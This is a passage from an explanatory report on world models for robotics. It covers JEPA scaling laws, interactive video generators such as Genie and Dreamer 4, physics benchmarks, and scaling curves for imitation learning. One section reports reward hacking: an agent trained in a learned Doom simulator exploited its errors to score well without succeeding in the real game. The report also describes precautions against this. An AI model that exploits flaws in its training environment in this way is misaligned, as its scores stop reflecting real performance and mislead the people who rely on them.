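These results are impressive given how little robot data the system had, but in the pick-and-place tasks people did part of the planning. They supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, which may be why V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at simply grasping it. The system was also sensitive to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

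*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-point improvement in grasping on a real robot. V-JEPA 2 calculates its loss only on hidden blocks. The new version also calculates it on visible blocks, which forces the network to tie each block to a precise place and time, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). It also applies the loss at several depths inside the encoder. The score on Something-Something v2 rose only from 77.3%, for the best version of V-JEPA 2, to 77.7%. Better grasping seems to have required more spatial detail in the representation, although the theory behind these models recommends leaving detail out.

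### RoboJEPA and its scaling law

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such models improve predictably. It combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, totalling 15,022 hours of video. These cover only 6,692 hours of action because several cameras often filmed the same movement. The predictors had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and all used the same frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The largest training run took 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about enough to train a 10-billion-parameter language model on 1.6 trillion tokens.

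Their measure of error is the average distance between predicted and actual representations over nine steps, in scenes that the model has not seen. They tried four formulas and chose

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

A tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible error at higher levels of compute, whereas in an ordinary scaling law the share is constant. With the values fitted to real-robot recordings (E = 0.218, α = 1.91, γ = 0.0231), going from 10^20 to 10^21 operations removes about 46% of it, and going from 10^22 to 10^23 removes about 67%.

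The team fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. The predictions were off by 0.0006 on real-robot recordings, or about 0.3% of the total error, and by 0.0014 in simulation. This is close to the accuracy achieved for text. But the team chose the formula that best predicted the larger models, so those models were not an entirely independent test. The ordinary law was off by 0.002 on the real-robot data, which is also less than 1%.

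The choice of formula matters more when predicting the error of larger runs. The chosen law has an error floor of 0.218 and puts the largest run already at about 0.223. The ordinary law has a floor of 0.182 and predicts about 0.208 for a run ten times larger. The second-best of the four formulas also puts the floor near 0.2, so saturation looks more likely. Zholus and colleagues also conclude this and attribute the saturation to their repeated use of a fixed dataset. They expect further progress to require more, and more varied, robot data rather than just bigger models. If so, the shortage of robot recordings already limits this approach, however much ordinary video is available.

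Lower prediction error led to better planning, but not reliably. In simulated kitchens, larger training runs steadily improved a robot's ability to reach a position, whether or not it was holding an object. When a kitchen appliance blocked the direct path to the goal, performance depended only weakly on compute, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion.

The models had practised predicting only two steps ahead from their own output, and going around an obstacle requires predicting further ahead. When the team extended the practice to ten steps and added higher-resolution video in the last phase of training, performance rose predictably with compute. Models below 300 million parameters still got stuck behind the appliance. The ability to get around it appeared at about 10^21 operations and levelled off at about 10^22. The changes also lowered the error floor of the fitted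 law, so the "irreducible" error partly reflects how the team trained the models.

The hardest simulated task was pushing an object. No model succeeded with fewer than about 10^22 operations, even though success required only that the object move towards its target.

In tests on a real Franka arm, the team supplied one picture of the final result and no intermediate ones. They also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot controller built on a model pretrained on images and text.

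| Task | RoboJEPA, 4 billion | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 60% | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 21% | 27% | 53% |

The comparison with π0.5 is loose because that model received written instructions rather than a picture. Its training examples also contained few instructions to "lift" anything, which might explain its failures. The comparison between the two sizes of RoboJEPA is more informative, and the larger model did better on all three tasks. However, the success rate on the one task that combines several skills was 27%, far below what a useful household robot would need.

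### Does the argument against pixels hold up?

Video generators have become very good, which is evidence against the claim in LeCun's slides that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video. That claim is no longer tenable as a statement about making pictures. In September 2026 World Labs introduced *Atlas*, a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video with precise camera control. The company says that the model's performance improves with training compute and expects this to continue.

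His defenders can answer that pictures were never the goal, and V-JEPA 2 offers some evidence for this. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage, to plan for the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never managed to pick up and place an object. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action and succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. It also examined ten times as many candidate plans per round, so it evaluated each one about 150 times faster.

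This was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a team that specialised in it might have done better. But the difference in computation is large, plausibly because a planner has to predict thousands of possible futures, and generating pixels for each one adds computation that planning doesn't need.

There is also some evidence that predicting representations works better, besides taking less compute. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites an experiment in which training by prediction, rather than by reconstructing the input, made a video model's representations useful for choosing actions. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical bound that links a JEPA's training error to the quality of its plans. In its experiments, predicting representations was more robust than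 predicting the input when observations were unpredictable.

Pixel prediction does seem to teach a network something valuable, though. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) first trained an encoder to predict pixels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict its representations. Because these targets don't change, the method needs no slowly updated copy. The second network achieved state-of-the-art results on standard video tests. This fits a moderate version of LeCun's view, in which representations are the better target for the final model, but not his advice to "abandon generative models".

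A deeper problem is that a JEPA's prediction loss favours dropping whatever is hard to predict, even when it matters. A driver, for example, can't be sure whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, but still needs to consider the possibility. When Maes and colleagues converted LeWorldModel's predictions back into images, the general layout of the scene was right but finer details were partly lost, including the angle of the gripper, which a robot needs. V-JEPA 2.1's better grasping also suggests that it matters which details a representation keeps, as does RoboJEPA, whose predictors scaled well on V-JEPA 2.1's representations but not on V-JEPA 2's.

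Even if the representation keeps the pedestrian, a predictor with a single output can only predict something between the pedestrian stepping out and staying put, which is the same problem as the blurry ball. LeCun proposes adding an input, z, to represent whatever can't be determined from the model's observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that changing z produces different futures, all compatible with those observations. RoboJEPA has no such input and makes one prediction for each action. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a probabilistic JEPA, but its developers have only analyzed it in theory and tested it on toy problems.

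Measuring progress is also harder than it is for text. Language models that use the same tokens predict the same targets, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Each JEPA encoder creates its own targets, so a lower loss may not mean a better prediction. For example, halving every number in a representation would halve the distance between prediction and target without improving the prediction. RoboJEPA avoids this problem by using one frozen encoder for every model, but this means its scaling law describes how the predictor improves, not how the encoder learns from video.

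Balestriero and LeCun have a partial answer in SIGReg, which fixes the scale of the representation. In their image experiments, lower training loss went with higher accuracy on ImageNet. If the same is true of large video encoders, researchers could fit the kind of scaling curve that made progress in text easy to forecast. No such curve exists yet for V-JEPA 2, which its developers judged by its accuracy on a handful of tests.

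### What remains to be built

All these successes are in perception and control, such as recognising a movement, anticipating what a cook will do one second later or picking up a cup. They are good evidence for the weak claim that video helps machines act in physical space. The strong claim needs evidence about reasoning, for which its proponents rely on a plan for future systems.

In that plan, a JEPA hierarchy makes predictions at several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to get to the airport, the next plans to take a taxi, and the lower ones plan how to leave the building and hail it. Each level sets goals for the one below, so no level has to search through a long sequence of actions. LeCun regards this kind of search as the basis of reasoning in general, and nothing in the method restricts it to robots. The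 state could be a patient's condition and the action a drug, or the state could be a jet engine's and the action a change in fuel flow.

AMI Labs wants to build agents on this principle that can learn from any kind of sensor, remember past events, reason through many steps and respect safety limits, which the planner would treat as extra penalties to minimise. The idea addresses the main weakness of current models, since Maes et al. and Assran et al. both report trouble with long plans. But LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA all plan at a single level, and people still had to provide a picture of the goal in the real-robot tests. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president of world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", but declined to discuss its product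 plans.

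## What can interactive world generators supply that recorded data cannot?

A recording contains only what happened. If a robot in a video reached for a cup from the left, the footage doesn't show whether a reach from the right would have knocked it over. An interactive world generator can produce both versions for an agent to practise on, because it takes a new action as input before generating each frame.

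### How a generator makes a picture

Most video generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise. During training, the software takes a real frame x₁ (usually in compressed form) and mixes it with random noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the clean frame. The network f receives the mixture and the value of τ. In flow matching, a common form of diffusion training, the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the frame:

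loss = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate a new frame, the software starts from fresh noise, moves a short way in the predicted direction, makes a new prediction from there, and repeats until the noise is gone.

This is a squared error, like the one that made early video models produce blurry averages. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that the best prediction from pure noise is the average of the data. But the generator takes only a small step towards that average before predicting again. If a ball could bounce left or right, the random noise will resemble one of those outcomes slightly more than the other. Each step strengthens the resemblance until the frame shows one sharp ball. Different starting noise can produce the other outcome.

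Diffusion models typically need 64 or more steps to generate a frame, which is too slow for a user or an agent waiting for the next one. Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 needs only four, because its network also learns to do in one large step what would otherwise take two small ones. This and a leaner network design raised the speed from 0.8 to 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

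### Why generated worlds drift

An ordinary video generator can produce all the frames of a clip together, but an interactive one has to produce them one at a time because later frames depend on actions that haven't been chosen yet. It generates each frame from the latest action and its own previous frames. If it was trained with only real frames as history, its own slightly flawed frames are unfamiliar input, so the next frame has larger flaws. These errors build up, and the scene gradually becomes incoherent.

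Diffusion Forcing, a training method from 2024, gives each frame in a training clip its own noise level. The network might have to restore one frame when the frame before it is almost clean and the one before that is half noise, so it learns to work from imperfect earlier frames. During generation, the software can add a little noise to the earlier frames, which hides small flaws and makes the input more like the training data.

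Dreamer 4 uses this method, but Hafner and colleagues found it wasn't enough. A network that predicts the direction from noise to frame has to output fine, rapidly varying detail, and small errors in that detail build up over a long video. They had the network predict the clean frame instead and calculated the loss on that prediction. The change to the loss alone cut the Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, from 326 to 151.

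Even a low error rate adds up over thousands of frames. If each frame has a 99.9% chance of being free of serious errors, and errors are independent, the chance that a minute of video at 24 frames per second (1,440 frames) has none is 0.999^1,440, or about 24%.

| Reliability per frame | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 79% | 24% | almost 0 |
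| 99.99% | 98% | 87% | 24% |
| 99.999% | 99.8% | 99% | 87% |

Each extra nine of reliability gives about ten times as much error-free video. Real errors cluster, because one bad frame makes the next more likely to be bad. For the same average reliability, clustering would leave more minutes free of errors and put more errors in the rest. Many errors also don't matter for a given purpose. For example, a change in the wallpaper doesn't affect an agent learning to pick up a cup.

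Limited memory causes a separate problem. Dreamer 4 works from the last 9.6 seconds of video, and Genie 3 from up to a minute, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. When something has been out of view for longer than that, the generator has to make it up again. A conventional game engine avoids this problem by storing the fact that a door is locked until something unlocks it.

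### How a generator responds to actions

The easiest way to make a generator action-conditioned is to train it on video with a record of the actions, but most video has no such record. Dreamer 4 takes in video frames alternating with keyboard and mouse inputs, and learns which frames tend to follow which inputs.

The first Genie, from early 2024, learned from unlabelled video alone how to respond to actions, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). To build it, Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained two networks together on footage of platform games. One took the frames so far and the next frame, and summarised the change as one of eight codes. The other predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so they are most useful for conveying what can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mostly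 whether the player ran left, ran right or jumped.

These codes are called latent actions. After training, the first network is no longer needed, and a player can choose the codes by pressing buttons. The codes have no labels, so the player has to try them to find out which one means "jump".

A latent action describes a change on the screen rather than a motor command, so a robot would still need some recordings that connect the two. To measure how much labelled data this might take, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only part of it, using a placeholder for the missing actions instead of latent codes. On two measures of accuracy, 100 hours of actions gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set gave, and 10 hours gave 53% and 75%.

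In a further test, the model was trained with action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes. It then had to predict the effects of actions in two other regions of the game, filled with lava and black towers, for which it had been trained only on unlabelled video. It still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement. This is encouraging for the use of web video, but all the footage came from one game with one set of controls, and a video of a human hand is a much less direct guide to what a robot's gripper will do.

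### Genie, Cosmos and Atlas

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the scene stays consistent "for minutes of continuous interaction". However, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not compare it with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, which needs a full mouse and keyboard.

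In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and guidance from Google's Gemini models. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) opened it to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. A Chinese news report, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (虎嗅网, 2026), uses the example of a kitchen fire to explain Gemini's role. After the flames, a pure video generator may produce unrelated changes, when smoke should come next, then the sprinklers, then people reacting. In Genie 4, a Gemini model monitors the frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened. Some of the system's ability to simulate cause and effect therefore comes from a model that learned much of what it knows from text. The strong claim predicts the reverse, that video will teach language models to reason.

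Longer interaction remains difficult. Google DeepMind says on its *Genie 4* page that the model supports "around a minute of continuous interaction", while 虎嗅网 cites a report in The Verge of up to two minutes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3. The company warns that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complex edits. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter critique, includes descriptions by viewers of the launch videos of a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet. These are anecdotes, but they come from footage that the developers chose to publish.

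NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of open models that process text, images, video, sound and actions. Given a camera image and a planned robot movement, they can generate a video of the result. On the company's test of this ability, the larger model scored 26.0 and the smaller one 25.5, compared with 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a specialised model. The larger model also scored only slightly higher than the smaller one on generating video from text, at 80.0 compared with 79.4. NVIDIA presents synthetic video as the immediate use for the models, and training environments as a long-term goal.

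Atlas, from World Labs, organizes its memory more spatially, assigning each image in its context a position in 3D space. When the camera returns to a place, earlier views of that place can guide the new frame. World Labs says that a scene stays consistent however many camera paths a user tries. The company also says that performance improves with training compute, but it doesn't say how quickly, so the claim is of little use for forecasting. Atlas's minute-long videos demonstrate control of the camera, which is more useful to film-makers than to an agent that has to learn to open a drawer.

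### Turning compute into practice

The argument that generators could drive AI progress is that developers can train agents inside them. Reinforcement learning worked so well for mathematics and programming partly because a computer can make and check millions of attempts. A physical robot makes one attempt at a time, in real time, and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said that the availability of rich and varied training environments had traditionally been a bottleneck, and suggested that generated worlds could provide a "limitless curriculum". If so, developers could produce more experience for agents simply by using more compute.

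Practice in a generated world looks cheap. Dreamer 4 runs at about the speed of the real game on one graphics processor, so an hour of practice takes about an hour of computing. If that hour costs $3 (another invented figure), it is a twentieth of the $60 per usable hour in the earlier teleoperation example. A developer can also run thousands of copies at once. But this comparison somewhat overstates the generator's advantage, because it leaves out the cost of training the generator, and an hour of an agent's trial and error is worth less than an hour of skilled demonstration.

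Practice also requires a way to tell success from failure. A game engine can record that a player has found a diamond, but a generator produces only pictures, or representations of them, so another network has to detect whether the attempt succeeded.

#### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues set Dreamer 4 the task of finding diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing the game during training. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because they first have to gather wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron. Training had three stages:

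1. The world model learned to predict video from the 2,541 hours of recorded play.
2. The team added outputs that choose actions, by imitating the players, and outputs that predict rewards, from a log of events in the recordings.
3. The agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning. Each practice run began from a real recorded situation, and the world model generated what followed.

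The team then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text with far more compute, and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, trained to imitate 270,000 hours of YouTube play, mostly got no further than making sticks.

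The most informative comparison is with a version of Dreamer 4 that stopped after the second stage, so it had the same world model and recordings but no practice. Practice raised the success rate, shortened the time to each milestone, and helped more with the harder milestones. This is good evidence that generated experience can teach an agent something that imitating the same recordings does not. Still, the success rate was very low, at seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play, and Minecraft is far simpler than a real kitchen.

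#### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for virtual worlds. The agent practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, in city scenes generated by Genie 3. A Gemini-based model scored each attempt, and the agent then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of a separate set of unpractised tasks in natural landscapes.

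The agent generalised from one kind of scene to another. However, Genie 3 generated the test scenes as well, so the agent could have benefited from learning patterns specific to Genie 3's output. Dreamer 4's result is stronger evidence in this respect, because its agent had to succeed in the actual Minecraft game.

#### Real robots

World Labs has the most ambitious results. In July 2026 it acquired SceniX, a robotics company. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) calls SceniX's system "real-to-sim-to-real". The team records a real task, including the robot, cameras, objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. To check the simulation, the team runs the same movements in the simulation and on the real robot. In one example, two robot arms pack a box, and the simulated objects end up in much the same positions as the real ones. The software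 then produces thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, camera angles and physical properties, and a controller trains on them.

World Labs says that controllers trained entirely in these simulations work on several kinds of real robot and can run for hours. If other laboratories can reproduce this, it would considerably ease the shortage of robot data. The company describes the controllers as having "zero real-world training data", which is true of the controllers but could mislead, because the simulation itself depends on measurements and demonstrations from the real task. The system also combines generated scenes with robotic simulation, so its success is only partly due to video generation. It reduces the number of real-world hours needed per task, but each new task still seems to require some real-world data.

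These experiments all support the weak claim, which is about skill in physical or simulated space. To establish a scaling law, researchers would need to vary the amount of practice or the size of the generator many times and measure success outside the generator each time.

### What a generator cannot teach

A generator's output depends on its training data, its design and random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about the world, so if W stands for the facts of physics, D for everything that went into building the generator, and G for the video it produces, then

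I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(A; B) is the amount of information that B provides about A. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. However long the generator runs, its videos can't reveal how slippery a new kind of packaging is if nothing in the data bears on the question. Dreamer 4 provides a simple illustration. When Hafner and colleagues trained a version without footage of Minecraft's lava-filled underworld, it generated that region poorly.

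This objection is less serious than it may seem, because practice can work out many consequences of existing information that imitating recordings leaves unexplored. A chess program given only the rules gains no new information about them by playing itself, but it can become far better than any human. However, the chess program has the exact rules, whereas a video generator has only an approximation of how the world behaves, and nobody has listed its errors.

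Varying the simulation, as World Labs does, makes up for some of the missing facts. A generator can't supply the weight of a particular box, but it can provide boxes of many weights, so that the robot learns a grip that works for all of them. Engineers must still know roughly what range of weights to include. Variation helps much less with effects that are missing from the simulation altogether, such as tape that sticks to the gripper.

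A more worrying problem is that reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns a reward, and exploiting an error in the generator may be the easiest way to earn one. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this in *World Models* (2018), when they trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned version of the game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the learned version but not in the real game. More practice in a flawed generator can therefore make an agent worse at the real task, even as its scores there go up.

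Dreamer 4's design includes several precautions that make this less likely:

- Training penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitating people, which keeps it mostly in situations that the recordings cover.
- The part of the network that predicts the world has no access to the agent's current task. Otherwise it could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds.
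- The world model learns its predictions from a uniform sample of the recordings. A sample weighted towards successful play would make its predictions too optimistic.

The first precaution keeps an agent close to human behaviour, which also makes it less likely to discover a much better strategy. This hardly matters for a robot loading a dishwasher, but it matters more to anyone who hopes that practice in generated worlds will take AI systems well beyond human ability, as playing against themselves did for chess programs.

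### How accurate is the physics?

The best-known test of a generator's physics is Physics-IQ, which consists of 66 real experiments, such as falling dominoes, filmed from three angles. The model gets the start of each video and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real footage, and how closely the pixels match. The experimenters filmed everything twice, and a score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

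*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that the original Physics-IQ test partly measured things other than an understanding of physics. Of its 198 text prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong. One described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed. In 59 of the videos, movements unrelated to the experiment affected the score. Correcting these faults considerably changed the ranking of six video generators, and the former leader, Wan 2.2, dropped to third place.

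Scores on the corrected test are still low. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 40.4 for LingBot-Video and 39.5 for Cosmos 3. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a specially trained model scored 43.6 when it started from a single image and 45.1 from a video clip. In the same paper, a version of Wan with 14 billion parameters scored 38.4 and a different version with 5 billion scored 29.2, which hints that scale helps. But more detailed prompts raised another model's score from 36.0 to 43.6, nearly as large a difference. The scores also somewhat understate the models' grasp of physics, because a generated domino that falls in a plausible but different direction loses points.

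Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid that problem by measuring whether a video obeys a physical law. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v, for example, should reach a height H and land at a distance R, where

H = v²/(4g) and R = v²/g, so H/R = 1/4

whatever the speed and the strength of gravity g. Software tracks the ball and checks the ratio. Other tasks check that two pendulums of equal length swing at the same rate, or that a wheel turns as fast as its forward motion requires. There are 40 tasks, which also cover optics, fluids, melting and magnetism. The team tested eight models, including Cosmos 3, on 1,280 videos in all, and the best overall score was 57.76 out of 100. A video can earn up to 15 of those points just for keeping its objects visible and continuous.

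Because the test uses ratios, it is easy to apply to any video, but it cannot detect some errors. A world with gravity at half its real strength would still give H/R = 1/4, and a robot that learned to catch a ball there would miss in reality. The test also measures each law in a short clip in which no agent intervenes. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Rädsch and colleagues tested Genie 4 or Atlas.

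Generators that score low on these tests can still be useful for training. The tests include capillary tubes and magnets, which few household robots will need to understand, and a robot that looks again after every movement can correct for a slightly wrong prediction. It matters more whether success in the simulation predicts success outside it. World Labs reports that its simulations can predict which of several controllers will do better on real hardware and in which conditions they will fail. A simulation doesn't need perfect physics to do that, as long as its errors affect all the controllers about equally. Training requires more accurate physics, because the controller can learn to exploit errors that work in its favour.

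## Does robot skill grow predictably with more demonstrations?

The most direct way to train a robot is to record people doing a task and have a network copy them. In 2026 several teams measured how robots improve as the amount of recordings grows, in one case to a million hours. More hours helped in almost every test, but the size of the improvement varied so widely that a developer can't yet use another team's curve to forecast a new robot's skill.

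### Learning by imitation

Engineers call the network that controls a robot its policy. It takes in an observation o, usually camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs actions. In imitation learning, each training example pairs an observation with the action a that a person took in that situation. Training changes the policy π to reduce

loss = average of ‖π(o) − a‖²

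This simple version averages over different demonstrations, a problem it shares with early video prediction. If half the demonstrators reach around a vase from the left and half from the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the vase. Many recent policies avoid this by generating actions the way diffusion models generate frames. They also produce several actions at a time. In *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy predicts 32 steps, carries out the first 24 and then takes a new observation.

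Researchers track progress with two measures. Prediction error compares the policy's actions with a demonstrator's on recordings left out of training, so it doesn't require running a robot. Success rate measures how often a running robot finishes the task. A policy with low prediction error can still fail because small errors build up as the robot moves, much as they do in a video generator. If the robot reaches a centimetre too short, its next image may show a situation that never occurred in the demonstrations. Conversely, a policy that takes a harmless detour on the way to a cup has a higher prediction error but can still finish the task. A smooth fall in prediction error as demonstrations increase is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a smooth rise in success rate.

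### Starting from language or from video

Robot recordings are too scarce to teach a policy everything, so engineers usually start with a network that has already trained on something else. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts with one pretrained on images and text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, as the field's equivalent of GPT-3. To build RT-2, Google trained a multimodal language model to output robot actions directly. Many later VLAs attach a second network, the action expert, which turns the language model's representations into continuous movement. A VLA can recognise a stapler before it has seen any robot data, so it needs that data mainly to learn how to move.

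NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a world-action model (WAM) as one that starts instead with a pretrained video generator or other world model and learns to connect changes in the scene with the actions that produce them. According to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), also from NVIDIA, VLAs cope well with new words and objects but struggle with unfamiliar movements in new places. The paper reports that its own WAM, DreamZero, improves generalisation more than twofold.

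Only some WAMs generate future video while the robot is working. In one *Open-HumanWAM* experiment, policies that based their actions on the current image alone succeeded in 46% of simulated trials with unfamiliar backgrounds. Policies that first generated the coming frames and then inferred the actions leading to them succeeded in 58%, but needed extra computation before every burst of movement.

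### Turning hands into robot actions

Most of the new studies pretrain on egocentric video, which is much cheaper to collect than teleoperation data, and then train the policy further on a small set of robot demonstrations. This second stage is post-training. The video first needs action labels, which software recovers in several steps:

1. It finds the hands in each frame and fits a three-dimensional hand model to them.
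2. It estimates how the camera moved. The camera is usually on the person's head, so a turn of the head would otherwise look like a movement of the hand.
3. It removes stretches in which the hands are out of view, barely move, or jump implausibly between frames.
4. It translates the remaining hand positions into movements that a robot could carry out.

For a robot with two-fingered grippers, the *Open-HumanWAM* team describes each hand with eight numbers. Three give the position of the wrist, four its orientation and one the opening of the gripper:

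g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Here d is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the other two distances are its values for a closed and an open hand. If those values are 2 and 10 centimetres, fingertips 4 centimetres apart give g = 0.25, which means the gripper is one quarter open. Robots with fingers need more detail. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the position and orientation of the wrist and all five fingertips, which takes 108 numbers for two hands.

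In *Open-HumanWAM*, a policy pretrained on 1,000 hours of unlabeled egocentric video succeeded in 13% of trials with new backgrounds. With labels for about half of the same footage, the success rate rose to 35%.

Footage with unreliable hand positions can still be useful. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, infers latent actions from the changes between frames, much as the first Genie did, and uses them to train a world model that supports the robot's policy. When the team used an off-the-shelf world model instead, the robot's average score in unfamiliar conditions fell from 75.5 to 46.8 out of 100.

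### Curves for prediction error

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, compared human and robot recordings directly. They pretrained the same WAM on 100 to 5,000 hours of either human or robot recordings, post-trained every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, and measured prediction error on further robot recordings. On 25 tasks absent from post-training, the error fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours of human video to 0.0204 with 5,000, but stayed near 0.025 regardless of the amount of robot data. Their figures imply an error of about 0.027 without this pretraining, so the robot recordings helped little with new tasks. On the 15 tasks used in post-training, the two sources produced nearly equal errors.

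The team fitted the results for human video with

L = a − b ln D

where D is the number of hours. Going by the first and last points, each tenfold increase in hours lowers the error on new tasks by about 0.0018, which is 9% of its level at 5,000 hours.

Comparing equal hours of human video and robot data favours the human video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots. The 100-hour human set contained about 45,000 trajectories (recorded movements), while the 100-hour robot set contained only 8,000. The comparison is fair for anyone who pays for data by the hour, but it doesn't show that one human trajectory is more useful for training than one robot trajectory.

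In the team's tests on a real robot, pretraining on human video raised success across three tasks from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with new ones. The baseline had no pretraining, so these tests don't show how human video compares with robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* later compared the two in simulation. With 100 hours of each, robot data did slightly better in new surroundings. With 5,000 hours of each, human video led by 52% to 46% when the backgrounds were new, and even 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data.

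Curves for larger collections look similar. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a VLA trained on 20,854 hours of labelled human video, for which prediction error again fell with the logarithm of the hours. The paper reports that this error correlated strongly with performance on a real robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, draws on 270,000 hours and fits a power law to prediction error after post-training:

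L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is now the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants for each group of tasks, such as sorting and hanging clothes. Unlike the laws for text, the formula has no minimum error, so it predicts that the error will keep shrinking towards zero. Some error will remain, though, because people rarely fold a shirt in exactly the same way twice. The company also found that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. More pretraining data also raised success rates in blind tests on real robots, but the fitted law does not cover success rates.

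An overall error can hide large differences between the parts of a movement. Yuan and colleagues held the robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in wrist position fell by 20% for a VLA and 19% for a WAM, but the errors in wrist rotation and in the fingertips showed no consistent fall. The added human video seems to have helped the policies position the hand but not control the fingers. The test recordings came from the same robot datasets as the training data, so they did not test new tasks or places.

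In the same study, VLAs gained more from additional video, while WAMs had lower errors overall. The team suggests that because a WAM must predict video, it retains differences between human and robot hands that don't matter for the action. Its WAM also gained little when the researchers replaced a 14-billion-parameter video model with a 5-billion-parameter one. But *Open-HumanWAM* reports steady gains with the same smaller model, so the result may depend on the details of training.

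### Curves for success

*Open-HumanWAM* provides the most complete curve for finished tasks, although only in simulation. The team pretrained WAMs on increasing amounts of human video, then post-trained each model on 50 two-armed tabletop tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. They tested the models on the same tasks, first in the demonstration setting and then with new backgrounds and table surfaces. A harder version also changed the lighting and table height and added clutter.

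From 100 to 10,000 hours, success in the original setting rose from 71% to 80%, and with new backgrounds from 25% to 58%. The team fitted

success rate = a + b log₁₀ H

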